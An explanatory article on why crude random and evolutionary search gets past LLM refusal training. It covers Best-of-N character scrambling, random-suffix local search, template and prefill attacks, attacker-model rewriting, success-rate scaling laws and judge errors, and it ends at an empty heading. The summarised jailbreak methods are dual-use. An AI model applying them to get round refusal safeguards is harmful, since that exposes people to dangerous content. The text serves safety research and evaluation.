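# Why Random Search Breaks Refusal Training, and What This Shows About How Models Represent Refusal

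## How models learn to refuse, and how search tests refusal

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers who release one as a chat assistant also train it to decline some requests, such as requests for help building a weapon or stealing an identity. This is called refusal training. A jailbreak is an input that gets a harmful answer from the model despite this training. Some jailbreaks take ingenuity, but others come from crude search, which means trying many random or slightly altered versions of a request and keeping whatever works, without using gradients or a theory of the model.

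Researchers have offered four explanations of why random search succeeds with so little effort. First, any model that picks its words partly at random may eventually fail to refuse if someone asks often enough. Second, refusal training may change little beyond the first few words of an answer. Third, it may make refusal depend on a few internal directions that a stray input can disturb. Fourth, the weakness may come from the structure of the models themselves. All four could be true at once, and telling them apart takes some background on how models produce answers and what a search can learn from them.

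### From probabilities to an answer

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The software running the model draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so a 300-token answer takes 300 draws.

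A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. The software divides every logit by the temperature T before applying softmax, so a token with logit z gets a probability proportional to exp(z/T). Suppose only two first tokens are possible, one starting a refusal and one starting a compliant answer, and the refusal token's logit is 4 points higher. The compliant token then has a 1.8% chance at T = 1, 0.03% at T = 0.5, and 12% at T = 2. At temperature 0 the software always takes the top token, so repeating a request usually produces the same answer. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) reports little gain from sending the same request 500 times at that setting. Above 0, softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, although many systems cut off the least likely tokens before drawing.

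A prompt therefore determines a distribution over answers, and any one answer is a single sample from it. In *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*, Zhou and Wang (2026) forced models to begin their answers to each of 100 harmful requests with each of the 100 most likely first tokens in turn, and sampled 100 continuations every time. Among the requests where the most likely first token led to no harmful answers, 34.5% in Qwen 3.8 and 68.1% in Gemma 4 had some other first token that led to a harmful answer at least half the time. The models rarely produce those first tokens. In Gemma 4, the average risk of a harmful answer to a plain request was 14% when all first tokens counted equally, but 3.5% when each was weighted by its probability.

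### How developers train refusal

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. The result, a base model, has had no lessons in declining anything. Developers then usually apply supervised fine-tuning: they collect requests with the answers they want, and adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make those answers more probable. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* writes the quantity to minimise as a weighted sum, *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) being one of several papers on the price of safety training:

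loss = α × (loss on refusals to harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (loss on answers to harmless requests)

Each loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the desired answer. A larger α puts more weight on safety and may make the model less useful, including by making it refuse harmless requests (over-refusal). The formula doesn't include the harmful answer, which becomes less likely only because the refusal becomes more likely.

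In preference training, developers supply pairs of answers to the same request, one chosen as better and one rejected. Direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) found that its model assigned low probability to human-written refusals, and that training on them inflated its refusal rate and made it forget other skills. Refusals that the model had generated itself caused neither problem. Many developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a reward function grades them, and a penalty discourages drift from the earlier version of the model.

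In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared methods of training three base models to refuse. They measured attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests in a test set for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. On a set mixing plain and disguised requests, the ASR for Llama 3.1 8B was 65.5% before training, 34.3% after supervised fine-tuning and 1.2% after preference training. But both methods also made the model refuse more harmless requests that sound alarming. It refused 6% of a set of these before training, 59.6% after supervised fine-tuning and 34.4% after preference training.

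Preference training is not always more effective than supervised fine-tuning. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) follows the released stages of the open model OLMo 3 7B, whose rate of unsafe answers on one benchmark fell from 39.0% to 3.0% with supervised fine-tuning. DPO then raised the rate, which was 3.9% in the finished instruction-following model. The results probably disagree partly because the data differ. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem drew their preference pairs from a safety dataset, whereas a developer's pairs usually teach writing and instruction following as well. Their two methods also used different amounts of data, so the gap between 34.3% and 1.2% is not due to method alone.

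### Directions in the residual stream

Refusal must be implemented somewhere inside the model. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which keep a vector, a list of typically thousands of numbers, at every token position. This vector is called the residual stream. It starts as a representation of the token alone. Each layer takes it as input and adds to it the output of an attention step, which brings in information from earlier positions, and the output of a small neural network (an MLP), which works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits.

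A direction in this space is a vector r of length 1, and the dot product r·x measures how far a residual-stream vector x extends along it. To find a candidate for refusal, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged the vectors for harmful instructions, averaged those for harmless ones, and subtracted. The difference alone would prove little, since the two sets of instructions also differ in topic and tone. The test is to intervene. One can add the difference to the stream and see whether the model starts refusing harmless requests, or one can ablate the direction, replacing every x with

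x′ = x − (r·x)r

which deletes the component along r and leaves everything at right angles to it alone. In two dimensions, with r along the first axis, (3, 4) becomes (0, 4).

Saying that refusal lies along r means that both interventions work, as Arditi and colleagues reported for 13 chat models. If refusal needs several directions, together they form a refusal subspace. In experiments by Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, each training method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those of the other methods. Someone who can only send prompts cannot ablate a direction, but a prompt changes the vectors and may happen to change them along r.

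### Four kinds of search

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes automated attacks as one loop in which the attacker proposes candidate prompts, scores them, selects some, and updates how it proposes new ones. The attacker can base the score only on what it has access to. This may be just the text of the model's answers, or also the probabilities of output tokens, or the model's weights and internal vectors.

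Independent random tries need the least information. The method of Hughes and colleagues randomly alters a request, such as by changing its capitalization, and stops once a judge (a classifier or person) decides that an answer is harmful. Failed tries don't influence later ones, so the method is easy to run in parallel. It is also wasteful, because it treats a prompt that almost worked the same as a hopeless one.

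Random local search repeatedly changes a small part of a prompt at random and keeps the change if a score improves. The score is usually the probability that the model's response begins with a compliant opening, so the search can progress long before the model gives a harmful answer. The search requires output probabilities, which not every commercial service reveals.

An evolutionary search scores a population of prompts, discards the worst, and produces new ones by altering and recombining the rest. The scores may come from the model's output probabilities or from a judge that grades the text. Nasr and colleagues had another language model suggest the alterations. This makes the search no longer very crude, since it uses a good deal of knowledge about language.

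Gradient-guided search uses the model's internals to calculate how a small change in each input token would affect the probability of a compliant answer. But tokens can only be replaced whole, so the gradient is a rough guide to promising replacements, which the attacker then has to test by running the model. According to figures from Nasr and colleagues, the best-known method of this kind uses about 256,000 queries on one short string. They consider current gradient attacks unreliable and generally recommend searching in text directly.

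Some published attacks involve little search. *SoK*, a survey of jailbreaks by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), sorts attacks into seven types by mechanism, including low-search methods such as role-play strategies and long conversations. Most of the attacks in the survey need only the ability to send prompts and read answers.

### Two landscapes

Researchers often picture refusal as a landscape, where height is the chance of a harmful answer. Position in the landscape can represent either the prompt, with the weights held fixed, or the weights, with the prompts held fixed. Crude search changes only the prompt, so it explores only the first kind of landscape.

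*Gradient Cuff* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2024) measured how sharply a model's probability of refusing changes near a given prompt. It estimated the probability by giving the model the same prompt repeatedly and counting refusals, then repeated this after nudging the vectors that represent the prompt's words. In the two models studied, the probability changed more sharply around malicious requests than around benign ones. This fits the idea that small edits to a prompt can change whether a model refuses, but only loosely, because the nudged vectors don't correspond to actual text and real edits change the vectors in discrete jumps.

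Refusal responds quite differently to changes in the weights. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, added increasing amounts of random noise to the weights of four chat models and tested each version on 80 harmful requests. Refusal held steady near the original weights and then collapsed almost all at once, while general ability declined gradually. They named the region where refusal held steady the safety basin. Stable refusal under random noise does not guarantee safety under further training, which moves the weights in a chosen direction. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that training on Alpaca, a harmless set of instructions and answers, weakened refusal in all 21 trials across seven chat models, by a median of 22 percentage points.

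A model can sit in a broad basin and still be vulnerable to many jailbreak prompts. Peng and colleagues found that adding slight noise to a model's weights made many jailbreak prompts that had worked on the original weights fail, but left ordinary refusals intact. That suggests such prompts exploit fine details of one particular set of weights. Adding noise is still a weak defence because, as Peng and colleagues point out, an attacker can search for prompts that work on several noisy copies at once.

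### Counting successes

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, treat each attempt as a chain: an attacker produces a prompt, the model answers, and a judge returns 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. ASR@1 is the expected share of requests that score 1 when each gets a single attempt. ASR@N is the share that score 1 at least once in N attempts. If request i has per-attempt probability pᵢ, and attempts are independent, then

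ASR@N = the average over all requests of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ

The success rate over many attempts has to be calculated for each request before averaging, because two test sets with the same ASR@1 can have different success rates after more attempts. If every request has a 1% chance of success per attempt, ASR@1 is 1% and the success rate after 100 attempts is 63%. If half the requests have a 2% chance and the other half can never succeed, ASR@1 is still 1%, but the rate after 100 attempts is 43%.

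It also matters whether the N attempts are new prompts or new answers to the same prompt. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports that prompts from one gradient-guided attack on Llama 3.1 8B had an ASR of 0.32 with one answer per prompt and 0.65 with fifty.

The judge's mistakes accumulate by the same arithmetic. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, and its errors are independent, then when it reads 1,000 harmless answers to each request, it will flag at least one answer for 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, of the requests. A model that never gave a harmful answer would therefore appear to have an ASR@1000 of about 63%.

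On hard cases, real judges wrongly flag more than one in 1,000 failed attempts. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) checked six judges against human labels, and the best wrongly flagged 5.8% of the failed attempts in one collection and 3.9% in another. At 3.9%, a judge given fifty independent failed attempts per request would wrongly flag at least one attempt for 86% of requests. That figure is too high for a typical search, because most failed attempts end in a plain refusal, which is easy to recognise, and the second collection left refusals out. The errors are also not independent, since a judge that misreads one answer to a request may well misread the next.

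*The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes asking the judge about the same answer several times and requiring agreement. This removes errors caused by the judge's randomness, but doesn't help when the judge misclassifies an answer every time. Hughes and colleagues reviewed all flagged answers by hand, which exposed another problem. A false alarm ends the search for that request early, so removing it afterwards can make the measured success rate too low.

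Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* how much the ASR depends on the judge. They gave Llama 2 7B Chat 50 harmful requests with the wording unchanged. When they tried each request once, their strictest judge, a language model with written criteria, counted none of the answers as harmful. They then tried each request 100 times at temperature 0.8. The ASR was 100% with a judge that only checked for the absence of refusal phrases, 80% with a trained classifier and 50% with the strictest judge. Some of the supposed successes were incoherent, but an informal reading by hand still found a harmful answer for about 42% of the requests.

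## What random and evolutionary search has achieved

The best-known demonstration of crude search is Best-of-N jailbreaking, which Hughes and colleagues tested in 2024 on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set. They made random variants of each request by scrambling letters, switching capitals and altering characters while keeping the text readable, and sent up to 10,000 variants per request.

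Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the strongest models of that year, gave a harmful answer to one of the 159 requests (0.6%) when each was asked once in plain words. The ASR rose to 41% with 100 variants per request and to 78% with 10,000. The full search reached 89% on GPT-4o and 50% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. A run of up to 100 variants on GPT-4o cost only $9 and had an ASR of 50%. Hughes and colleagues later added that the method works on o1, an early reasoning model.

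The success count is generous in that it includes incomplete answers, as long as they contain any information relevant to the request. However, the team describes most of the answers as comprehensive.

Special safety training made the search less successful but did not stop it from working. One version of Llama 3 8B was defended by circuit breaking, which disrupts the internal states that lead to harmful answers. After 10,000 variants, the search had succeeded on 52% of requests to this model, compared with 94% for an ordinary Llama model of the same size.

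The same approach works on images and speech. Hughes and colleagues varied the font, colour and position of requests written in images, and the speed, pitch and background noise of spoken requests. With 7,200 variants, the ASR was 56% for images on GPT-4o and between 59% and 87% for speech on four audio models. Images were consistently less effective than text on the same model.

### What the random changes contribute

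Altering a request clearly does more than give the model extra chances to produce a harmful answer. Hughes and colleagues tested this by sending each request 500 times unaltered at temperature 1. Five hundred altered variants succeeded on between 24% and 68% of requests, depending on the model, which was 3.5 to 22 times the rate for unaltered repeats. The researchers also repeated the whole search at temperature 0, where nearly all the variation has to come from the prompts. The attack success rate for text fell by only 0.7 percentage points on Claude 3 Opus, and by 27.7 points on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had the largest drop.

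Across text, images and speech, however, successful variants drew harmful answers only about 20% of the time when the team sent them again. For text, the figure ranged from 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At temperature 0, a variant tended to work either nearly every time or almost never. The team also gave models lists of successful and failed variants, and the models identified no difference between them. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the method exploits randomness rather than discovering reliable harmful patterns.

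That conclusion may be a little too strong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused all 100 variants of 59% of requests, so on a typical request no more than one or two variants in 100 can have worked. A variant that works again 46% of the time is therefore very unusual. The search does find prompts that the model refuses much less reliably than normal, even if it still refuses them about half the time.

Some requests are also harder than others across models. Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by the number of tries each needed, and the rankings for different models mostly correlated at 0.6 to 0.8. The ranking for the model with circuit breaking correlated with the others at only 0.3 to 0.5, which suggests that this defence protects different requests from those protected by ordinary refusal training.

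Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, tested random changes with far fewer attempts per request, trying 25 variants of each of 450 requests on 17 models. They always took the model's most likely answer, so an unaltered request had only one chance to succeed. Changing scattered characters raised the success rate by at least 10 percentage points on nearly all the models. Inserting a block of random characters helped less, in some cases less than half as much. Vega and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that scattered changes break up the request's familiar tokens more, producing token sequences unlike any in the refusal training data.

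When Vega and colleagues let the models sample their answers, the result reversed, and 25 unaltered repeats generally did better than 25 altered ones. Only deleting characters still helped, on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Phi 3. This seems to contradict the control experiment of Hughes and colleagues. The number of tries may partly explain the difference, since rare successes can easily be missed in 25 tries. Hughes and colleagues also combined several kinds of change in each variant. The scoring differed too, because Vega and colleagues tried to limit false alarms by counting a request as broken only if the share of harmful answers among the 25 passed a threshold. That rule can exclude a request that drew only one harmful answer, which Best-of-N would count as a success. The advantage of altered prompts over plain repetition is therefore well supported for hundreds of tries on the models of 2024,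 but not for a couple of dozen.

### Search guided by a score

In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024), Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion placed each of 50 harmful requests in a handwritten template and appended a string of tokens. They then used random local search, for up to 10,000 steps, to find a string that made a compliant first word more probable. They accepted an answer only if GPT-4, acting as judge, gave it the highest harmfulness score.

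On Llama 2 7B Chat, the template alone had an ASR of 0%. Adding random search raised it to 50%, and starting the search from a string that had already worked on an easier request raised it to 100%. On Llama 3 8B, the template alone also had an ASR of 0%, and adding random search was enough to raise it to 100%.

These results depend a good deal on the handwritten templates. On GPT-4o, the standard template failed completely and search barely helped, but a template written for that model succeeded 72% of the time before any search and 100% after search from a reused string. The template mattered even more on R2D2, a model trained to resist strings appended to requests. Search from a reused string reached only 12% with the standard template, while a template with a different structure reached 90% without search.

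*Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) introduces RAILS, which is also a random local search but uses no templates. Its simplest version had an ASR of 42% on Llama 2 7B Chat, against 45% for GCG, the best-known gradient-guided method, with the same string length and number of evaluations (250,000). The margins of error were 4 and 5 points, so the gradient gave no measurable advantage.

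With its additions, RAILS reached 80% on the same budget. Nurlanov and colleagues attribute most of the gain to saving candidates throughout the search, including some with middling scores, and then checking which ones led the model to a full harmful answer. The score measures only the probability of a compliant opening, and a model can begin compliantly and then refuse. A string with the best possible score may fit the opening too closely and fail to produce the rest of the answer.

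They also compare RAILS with earlier methods on three widely used open models, taking the earlier figures from published benchmarks:

| Method | What people supply | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN (evolutionary) | Handwritten jailbreaks to start from | 2.4% | 2.4% | 90.2% |
| GCG (gradient-guided) | No template | 43.9% | 9.0% | 90.2% |
| Template with random local search | A template, often adapted to the model | 82.0% | 95.0% | 82.9% |
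| RAILS | No template | 90.2% | 92.7% | 100.0% |

The third row is the method of Andriushchenko and colleagues, which scores below 100% here, with a different set of requests and a different judge from those in their paper. The table also lists best results without holding search effort equal, so it is a poor guide to efficiency.

AutoDAN, a genetic method, nearly always succeeded on Vicuna, which has had little safety training, but almost never on the two Llama models. It may have done badly on Llama because recombining known jailbreaks keeps the search close to prompts that developers have already trained their models to refuse, whereas random strings of tokens can reach prompts that training never covered. The evolutionary attacks of Nasr and colleagues did much better against published defences, but they used a language model to suggest changes to the prompts.

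Anthropic did not reveal output probabilities for its Claude models, which ruled out a direct search, so Andriushchenko and colleagues tried strings they had found on GPT-4. These worked on every request with Claude 3 Sonnet and on none with Claude 3 Opus. The team broke Opus by writing the beginning of its answer themselves, which requires no search. Nurlanov and colleagues also had mixed results with strings they had found on open models, with success rates of 82.9% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 22% on GPT-4 Turbo.

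### Costs, and attackers that write well

The number of tries is a poor measure of how much computation an attack uses. Best-of-N generates up to 10,000 full answers per request, and a full RAILS search tests over 600,000 strings, but scoring a string takes much less computation than generating a full answer because the software only has to compute the probability of a short opening. In *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026) therefore counted arithmetic operations and fitted a curve of success against computation for each attack. They compared four kinds of attack: optimization of token strings, repeated sampling with selection, genetic search, and attacks in which a language model rewrites its own prompt after each failure.

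Attacks that rewrite prompts in ordinary language tended to be the most efficient, ahead of optimization. When Wang and colleagues started the two approaches from the same state, rewriting made better progress. Crude search requires little skill or access, but probably a lot of computation. Someone with a good attacker model and a fixed amount of computation would do better to use the model to rewrite prompts. Misinformation was generally easier to obtain than any other harmful content.

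That advantage depends on how capable the attacker model is. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairings of an attacker model with a target model, using four attacks that imitate human persuasion and probing. They first removed the attackers' refusal training so that none would refuse the task. Each pairing got up to 25 tries at each of 50 HarmBench requests. They measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

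Average success rose almost linearly with the attacking model's score, but success fell steeply once the target scored higher than the attacker. The exceptions were four early Llama models, which were much harder to break than expected for their capability, presumably because Meta gave them unusually heavy safety training. Panfilov and colleagues forecast that human testers, whose ability is fixed, will become steadily less effective as models improve.

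This forecast does not apply to random search. An attacker model has to think of an argument that its target will accept, and its success correlated more strongly with its scores in subjects such as psychology than with its scores in science and mathematics. Scrambling letters takes no such ability, so a target gains no protection simply from being more capable than its attacker. A more capable model might still resist random changes better for other reasons, for example because it recognizes a harmful request however it is spelled. The evidence on this is mixed. Larger models were usually safer in the experiments of Vega and colleagues, but the largest Phi 3 model was less safe than the smallest. In the Best-of-N experiments, attacks succeeded more often against GPT-4o than against Llama 3 8B with circuit breaking, a far smaller model, so special training can matter more than capability.

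### Deployed models in late 2026

The models in most of these experiments are now old, and developers have since added other protections to their strongest models. The research organization FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to break the safeguards of four leading systems reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for less than $300, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were not broken.

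A system can withstand random search even if the model inside it would not refuse. Anthropic released one model in two forms: Claude Fable 5, which has added safeguards that block high-risk tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos 5, which a small number of trusted partners can use with the relevant safeguards lifted. Some of the blocking comes from classifiers, separate programs that check for dangerous content. As a safety margin, Anthropic sets them to block some harmless requests too, and it made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A random variant therefore has to get past both the classifiers and the model's own refusal training. If a classifier stops it, the failure isn't evidence of how well the model learned to refuse.

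Public comparisons often fail to separate a model's own refusals from blocking by filters. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 1, 2026) introduced a Safety Index that combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, giving more weight to refusals. One of its five tests checks whether refusals hold up under common jailbreak techniques. Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their developers' own services and runs open models locally without safety classifiers. These are realistic conditions for an attacker, but a commercial model may outscore an open one because of a filter. The index also covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, so it does not measure refusal in general.

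*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports the most detailed recent figures, from attacks on Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and the later Claude Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests. An answer counted as harmful only if at least four of five judge models from different companies agreed. In the strongest attack, an open-weight attacker model grew a tree of candidate prompts and pruned the branches that scored badly. This attack succeeded on 8.5% of requests with Opus 4.8, 5.0% with Fable 5 and 8.8% with Fable 5.1.

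The attacker models had about 30 billion parameters and were surely less capable than their targets, so Panfilov and colleagues would predict low success rates. The rates were low, but still well above zero. Most successes came within one or two rounds of rewriting, and further rounds added little. With Best-of-N on the models of 2024, by contrast, the success rate kept rising as the number of tries grew into the thousands.

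Fable 5's lower rate is partly due to missing responses. It responded to only 56% of attempts, against 91% for Opus 4.8. Among the prompts each model answered, the tree search succeeded about equally often, at 9.7% and 10.1%. Anthropic's classifiers may have caused some of the missing responses, in which case much of the difference between the two models has little to do with refusal training. That would also help explain why these results differ from FAR.AI's. The search almost never succeeded against Fable 5 on exploit development and ransomware, the sort of subject its filters cover, and succeeded most often on misinformation.

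Newer models are not always harder to break. A single persuasive rewording, with no search, worked on 0.4% of requests to Fable 5 and 7.6% of requests to Fable 5.1. Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1, which may account for some of the increase. OpenAI also noticed that its two GPT-6.2 models were less resistant to jailbreaks than earlier versions and adjusted what they refuse, according to company documentation cited in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

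Franco came closest to testing crude methods by applying six standard disguises, including ciphers, role-play and splitting a request into pieces, to every request without using feedback to change them. The disguises worked in 80 of 46,956 attempts (0.17%) on Opus 4.8 and in 0.04% of attempts on Fable 5. Someone who tries a well-known trick once or twice is therefore very unlikely to get past refusal in these models.

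It is harder to say how these models would hold up against thousands of random variants, because Franco's attacks did not include that kind of search. Static tests, such as those in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), don't answer this either, since they use prompts fixed in advance. If every request to Opus 4.8 had the same 0.17% chance of success on each independent attempt, 1,000 attempts on each would break 82% of the requests. If the 80 successes instead came from a small group of weak requests and the rest had no chance of success, the total would stay near 1% however long the search ran. This arithmetic also leaves out the chance that a provider may notice and close an account that sends thousands of garbled versions of one request. Still, the 2024 results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet show that a low success rate on the first attempt is not much reassurance by itself.

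## The view that many tries are enough

The simplest explanation for why crude search succeeds is that it makes many attempts, which requires no theory of how refusal works. If a model has a small chance of giving a harmful answer on each attempt, repeated attempts will eventually produce one. If that chance is one in a thousand, a safety test with a single attempt will usually miss it, but a search with 10,000 attempts will almost certainly get a harmful answer.

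The cleanest evidence comes from experiments that keep the request the same, so that only chance differs between tries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes sending 313 harmful requests to several models. When each model gave one answer per request, picking the most likely token at every step, all except Llama 3.2 1B gave harmful answers to fewer than 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, 6 to 60 times as many requests drew at least one harmful answer.

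Chances this small are hard to measure directly. According to *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), it may take around a million samples to reliably estimate the probability of something that happens once in 100,000 answers. A model can therefore pass any practical test and still fail regularly in public use, where even a one-in-a-million failure may happen thousands of times a day.

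The chance that a single attempt succeeds is small and varies widely between requests, which explains why search gets past refusal on some requests almost at once and on others only after thousands of tries.

### Why the hardest requests matter most

ASR@N is the average over requests of 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, where p is the probability that a single try succeeds on a given request and (1 − p)ᴺ is the chance that N independent tries all fail. When p is small, that chance is close to e^(−pN), so it depends on how p compares with 1/N. If p is ten times 1/N, the chance that every try fails is about 0.005%. If p is a tenth of 1/N, it is about 90%. The requests still unbroken after N tries are therefore roughly those with p below 1/N. At large N, ASR@N depends almost entirely on how many requests have p that small, and hardly at all on the average p.

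As an example, suppose that p varies across requests according to a Beta(0.4, 4) distribution, which Feng and colleagues use in a simulation. Its density is proportional to p^(−0.6) × (1 − p)³. The average p is 0.4/4.4, or 9.1%, but the distribution is very lopsided. Half the requests have a p below about 4%, 12% have one below 1 in 1,000, and 5% have one below 1 in 10,000. For a Beta(α, β) distribution the average has an exact solution:

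1 − ASR@N = Γ(α + β) Γ(β + N) / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + N)]

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. With these numbers and a large N, the right-hand side is close to 1.69 × N^(−0.4). The table compares this population with one in which every request has p = 0.09.

| Tries per request | ASR if p varies | ASR if every p is 0.09 | Average p of requests still unbroken, if p varies |
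|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.0% | 7.4% |
| 10 | 40.7% | 61.1% | 2.8% |
| 100 | 73.6% | 99.99% | 0.38% |
| 1,000 | 89.4% | 100% | 0.040% |
| 10,000 | 95.8% | 100% | 0.004% |

A test with one try per request would give about the same result for both populations. But an attacker who wants to break 96% of the requests needs 34 tries per request when every p is 0.09, and about 10,000 when p varies. For the same average p, variation always slows the attacker down, because extra tries are wasted on requests that would have been broken anyway. No request gets harder during the search, but progress becomes so slow because the easy requests drop out and leave those that were hard from the start, as the last column shows.

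The smallest probabilities matter most only to someone who wants to break nearly every query in a test set. To predict when a bad answer will first appear among millions of different queries, a developer should look at the largest probabilities. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) does this, using the highest probabilities in a sample of queries to forecast how risk grows as more people use a model. The forecast assumes that future queries resemble past ones.

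The formula also assumes that each try is fresh. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that N tries differ only if the attack alters the prompt at random or if the model or its defences behave randomly. It recommends checking this by counting the distinct answers to each request and dividing by N. This ratio was between 0.97 and 1 in its main experiments. Local and evolutionary searches break the assumption in another way, since each try builds on earlier ones and p changes as the search goes on. The case for "many tries are enough" is therefore about independent random tries, such as those in Best-of-N.

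### The power law and its challengers

Hughes and colleagues found a regular pattern in their Best-of-N results. When they plotted −log(ASR) against the number of tries, with both axes on logarithmic scales, the points for most models lay close to a straight line. That corresponds to a power law:

−log(ASR@N) = a × N^(−b)

Once the success rate is close to 100%, −log(ASR) is nearly equal to the share of requests still unbroken. Making ten times as many tries then multiplies that share by 10^(−*b*). In the Beta example *b* is 0.4, so each tenfold increase in tries reduces the share to about 40% of its previous value, from 10.6% after 1,000 tries to 4.2% after 10,000. Hughes and colleagues found that *b* was similar for many models, while *a* varied considerably.

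They then tested whether the line could forecast results. From the first 1,000 tries on text, they predicted the success rate after 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. Forecasts to 7,200 tries were off by 6.3 points for images and 2.5 for speech. The forecasts were consistently too low for the models that ended up with the highest success rates, so the true relationship may not be quite a straight line.

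The power law is also odd in itself, because for any one request the probability that all N tries fail falls exponentially with N, which is much faster. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) confirmed this request by request in the Best-of-N data. It also proved that, under mild conditions, the average across requests follows a power law with exponent b if and only if the density of p, the chance that a single try succeeds, is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero. This means there must be enough very hard requests, in the right proportions, that harder ones remain as the easier ones get through.

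This explains an exception that Hughes and colleagues had noticed. On Llama 3 8B the success rate rose faster than any power law. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the search broke every request to this model within its budget, so there was no tail of very hard requests to slow it down. (Some of those successes were probably false alarms, since manual review left a few requests to a Llama model of this size unbroken.)

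Schaeffer and colleagues can only guess why p would have the distribution that a power law needs. They suggest that test designers deliberately include a range of difficulty, and that researchers pay more attention to results that form neat patterns. If so, the exponent depends partly on the test set and not only on the model.

Feng and colleagues turned the idea into a forecasting method. They assume that p follows a Beta distribution, estimate α and β from a small number of tries per request, and calculate the success rate for a larger number. A simpler method estimates each p separately, but if 100 tries on a request all fail, it estimates p as zero and predicts that further tries will fail too. In a test that altered the letters of requests to Llama 3.1 8B, the simpler method predicted a success rate of 65.4% after 1,000 tries with one of the judges. The Beta method predicted 88.9%, and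 the actual rate was 88.0%. Over twelve combinations of attack, model and judge, the average error was 1.7 points for the Beta method and 12.0 for the simpler one.

In this account, the share of requests still unbroken after N tries shrinks like N^(−α), so a small α means slow progress. (Feng and colleagues state the opposite in one passage, but their own formula contradicts it.) An attack that does better on the first try can therefore fall behind after many tries. In attacks on GPT-4.1 mini, random letter changes did worse on a single try than a language model trained to write attack strings. By 15 tries the random changes were ahead, and after 1,000 their success rate was 92.6%, compared with 75.2% for the trained attacker. The trained attacker was more effective on average, but its success varied more between requests, and there were many it almost never broke.

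Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argue that strong attacks change the shape of the curve. They add an exponential term:

1 − ASR@N ≈ C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN)

Here μ depends on the hardest request in the population. If some requests have a p arbitrarily close to zero, μ is zero and the power law remains. If the hardest request has a p of p_min, which is above zero, then μ = −log(1 − p_min), and the exponential term eventually dominates. With a p_min of 1%, that term makes little difference after 10 tries but multiplies the unbroken share by about 0.00004 after 1,000.

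Halder and colleagues sampled answers from Llama and OLMo models, first with plain requests and then with attack strings from a gradient-guided method and a genetic one. Plain requests gave a power law, while attack strings could produce the faster exponential decline. The result also depended on how strong the attack was relative to the model. Under attack, Llama 3.2 3B departed clearly from the power law, but a stronger model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to it.

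They also offer a theory borrowed from the physics of disordered magnets. In this theory, possible answers form clusters, some of them unsafe, and an attack string shifts probability towards the unsafe clusters. A weak shift leaves some requests almost perfectly safe, but a strong shift leaves no request that safe. The theory concerns an artificial system with only two possible tokens. It shows that such a shift can produce both curves, but it is not evidence that language models work this way.

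### Biroli's barrier model

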